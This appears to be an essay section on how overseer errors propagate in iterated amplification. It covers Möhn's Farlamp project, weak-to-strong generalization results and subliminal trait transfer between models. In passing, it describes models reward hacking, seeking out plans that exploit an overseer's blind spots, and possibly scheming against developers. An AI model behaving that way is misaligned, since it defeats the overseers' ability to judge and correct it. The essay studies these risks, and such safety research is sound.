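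In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, independent researcher Richard Möhn proposed to study what happens when the overseer fails. He wanted to know when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it, and so whether the method always needs explicit reliability amplification. He planned to add failures to the 2018 system, adapt the system to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying answers, and test the effect of failures again.

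Möhn published his modified code as *rmoehn/amplification*. It injects errors into the overseer and can run a very small model on the repeated-shuffle problem from the 2018 paper. The model needs about 4,000 training steps to approach 100% accuracy, which takes roughly 25 minutes without a graphics processor. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Möhn reports one encouraging result: the model learned to be more reliable than its overseer.

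In the original experiments, the model was always less accurate than its group, but the program made no random errors that training could average out. If the errors Möhn injected were random, they were the easiest kind to average out, and his result would show that distillation can filter out an overseer's occasional errors, but not that it can correct a misconception.

Möhn says that the experiments yielded few insights. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. The project also ended early. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funders then rejected his applications. He left the field in March 2020 without publishing any results on reinforcement learning.

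### When the overseer gives rewards

The unfinished part of the project would have tested Christiano's remark that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01. Suppose that an action a deserves a reward R(a) between 0 and 1. The overseer gives that reward with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise gives some other reward B(a), also between 0 and 1. The average reward is

(1 − ε)R(a) + εB(a),

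which differs from R(a) by at most ε. A model that chooses the action with the highest average reward therefore gives up at most ε/(1 − ε) of the true reward, or about 0.0101 when ε is 1%.

Suppose a good transit plan deserves a reward of 0.9 and a dangerous one deserves 0, but the overseer fails 1% of the time. In the worst case, a failing overseer gives the good plan 0 and the dangerous one 1. The average rewards are then 0.891 and 0.01, so the model learns to propose the good plan every time. A model that imitated the overseer's answers might instead copy the failures.

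This protection requires the failure rate to be at most 1% for every action the model might take. Suppose instead that 1% of possible plans contain a flaw the overseer never notices, and that the overseer gives all of these plans full marks. It still misjudges only 1% of randomly chosen plans, but a model that tries 100 random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the flawed ones, and a model that tries 500 has a 99.3% chance. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, so it encourages the model to keep proposing such a plan, even though the plan's reward can be wrong by as much as 1.

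Rare disasters are another exception. If a plan has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that reduces the reward from 1 to 0, the risk lowers its average reward by only 0.001. An overseer error of 0.01 is ten times larger, so it can make the dangerous plan look better than a safe one. A model that took this risk a million times would cause about 1,000 disasters while still averaging a reward of about 0.999.

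### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what strong models learn from faulty teachers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct ones. To measure success, they calculated

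(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often scored above 0.5. But students usually scored only about 0.1 on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is closer to what an overseer does when giving rewards, so the low score is a bad sign for amplification.

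Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time, but these students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. Often a student first improved on its supervisor and then, as training continued, began to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

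The researchers reduced this copying by changing the training rule to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median score on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This works because the student has already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training. It would be dangerous where the student is confidently wrong, since the rule would then reinforce the error.

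Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of supervisor error at the same error rate. In one experiment, they gave the student a fixed set of numerical features for each science question and gave the supervisor only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly, including its mistakes, and it did little better than the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels.

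In a third test, the researchers made the supervisor's mistakes as easy as possible to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion. The average score fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence rule. The labels were no less accurate than before, so a supervisor's error rate alone is a very weak predictor of what a student will learn.

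Goel and colleagues (2025), whose measure of similarity between models appeared in the previous section, also found that students gained more from weak supervisors when the two models knew different things. What the student knows conflicts with mistakes that only the supervisor makes, but not with mistakes that both make.

This is a problem for iterated amplification, because the student usually starts with the same knowledge as the copies in the group that teaches it. If those copies share a misconception, the student should reproduce it very easily. But some of the group's errors come from combining many sub-answers, and a student that answers in a single call may be unable to predict them. Trainers could measure this by checking how often the student repeats its group's mistakes on questions with known answers.

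Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models in which each labelled data for a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Small steps can therefore reduce the damage from a weak teacher, but they do not reliably prevent errors from passing down the chain. The chains were short, with two intermediate models in the chess experiment.

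These experiments are several model generations old, and it is unclear whether newer models would copy more errors or fewer. In the original tests, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text. A model that can predict its overseer's mistakes may learn to repeat them more easily than it learns to work out the right answer.

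### Traits that the training data do not show

The obvious way to keep a group's mistakes out of the next model is to remove the bad answers before training it. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses a version of this for reward hacking, where a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Developers would remove the hacks from the model's outputs and train a second model on the rest.

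A filter may not need to be as reliable for this purpose as for reinforcement learning, because the second model only imitates what the filter lets through, while reinforcement learning would reward a model for getting hacks past it. Redwood hopes that the second model might therefore not learn to scheme against its developers, if such scheming arises only because training rewards hacks. That is plausible, but it assumes that removing the visible bad behaviour also removes the tendency behind it.

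Experiments gave a reason to doubt this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned animals.

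Harmful traits could also pass from teacher to student in this way. The researchers took a teacher that gave harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. They had it generate numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while students trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did.

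The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. The researchers proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

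Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any data at all, even lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. A student from a different base model has different weights to begin with, so the same outputs need not push it towards the teacher's traits.

In iterated amplification, trainers might start each new model from the same base and train it on the previous model's answers. A harmful tendency could then pass from round to round even if every answer in the training data were correct, leaving no wrong answer for a vote or a checker to reject. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be when the answers come from a person working with many copies of a model, since those answers may carry less of any one model's influence. Starting the next model from a different base might prevent the tendency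 from passing on this way, but it would not stop the model from learning visible mistakes in the answers.
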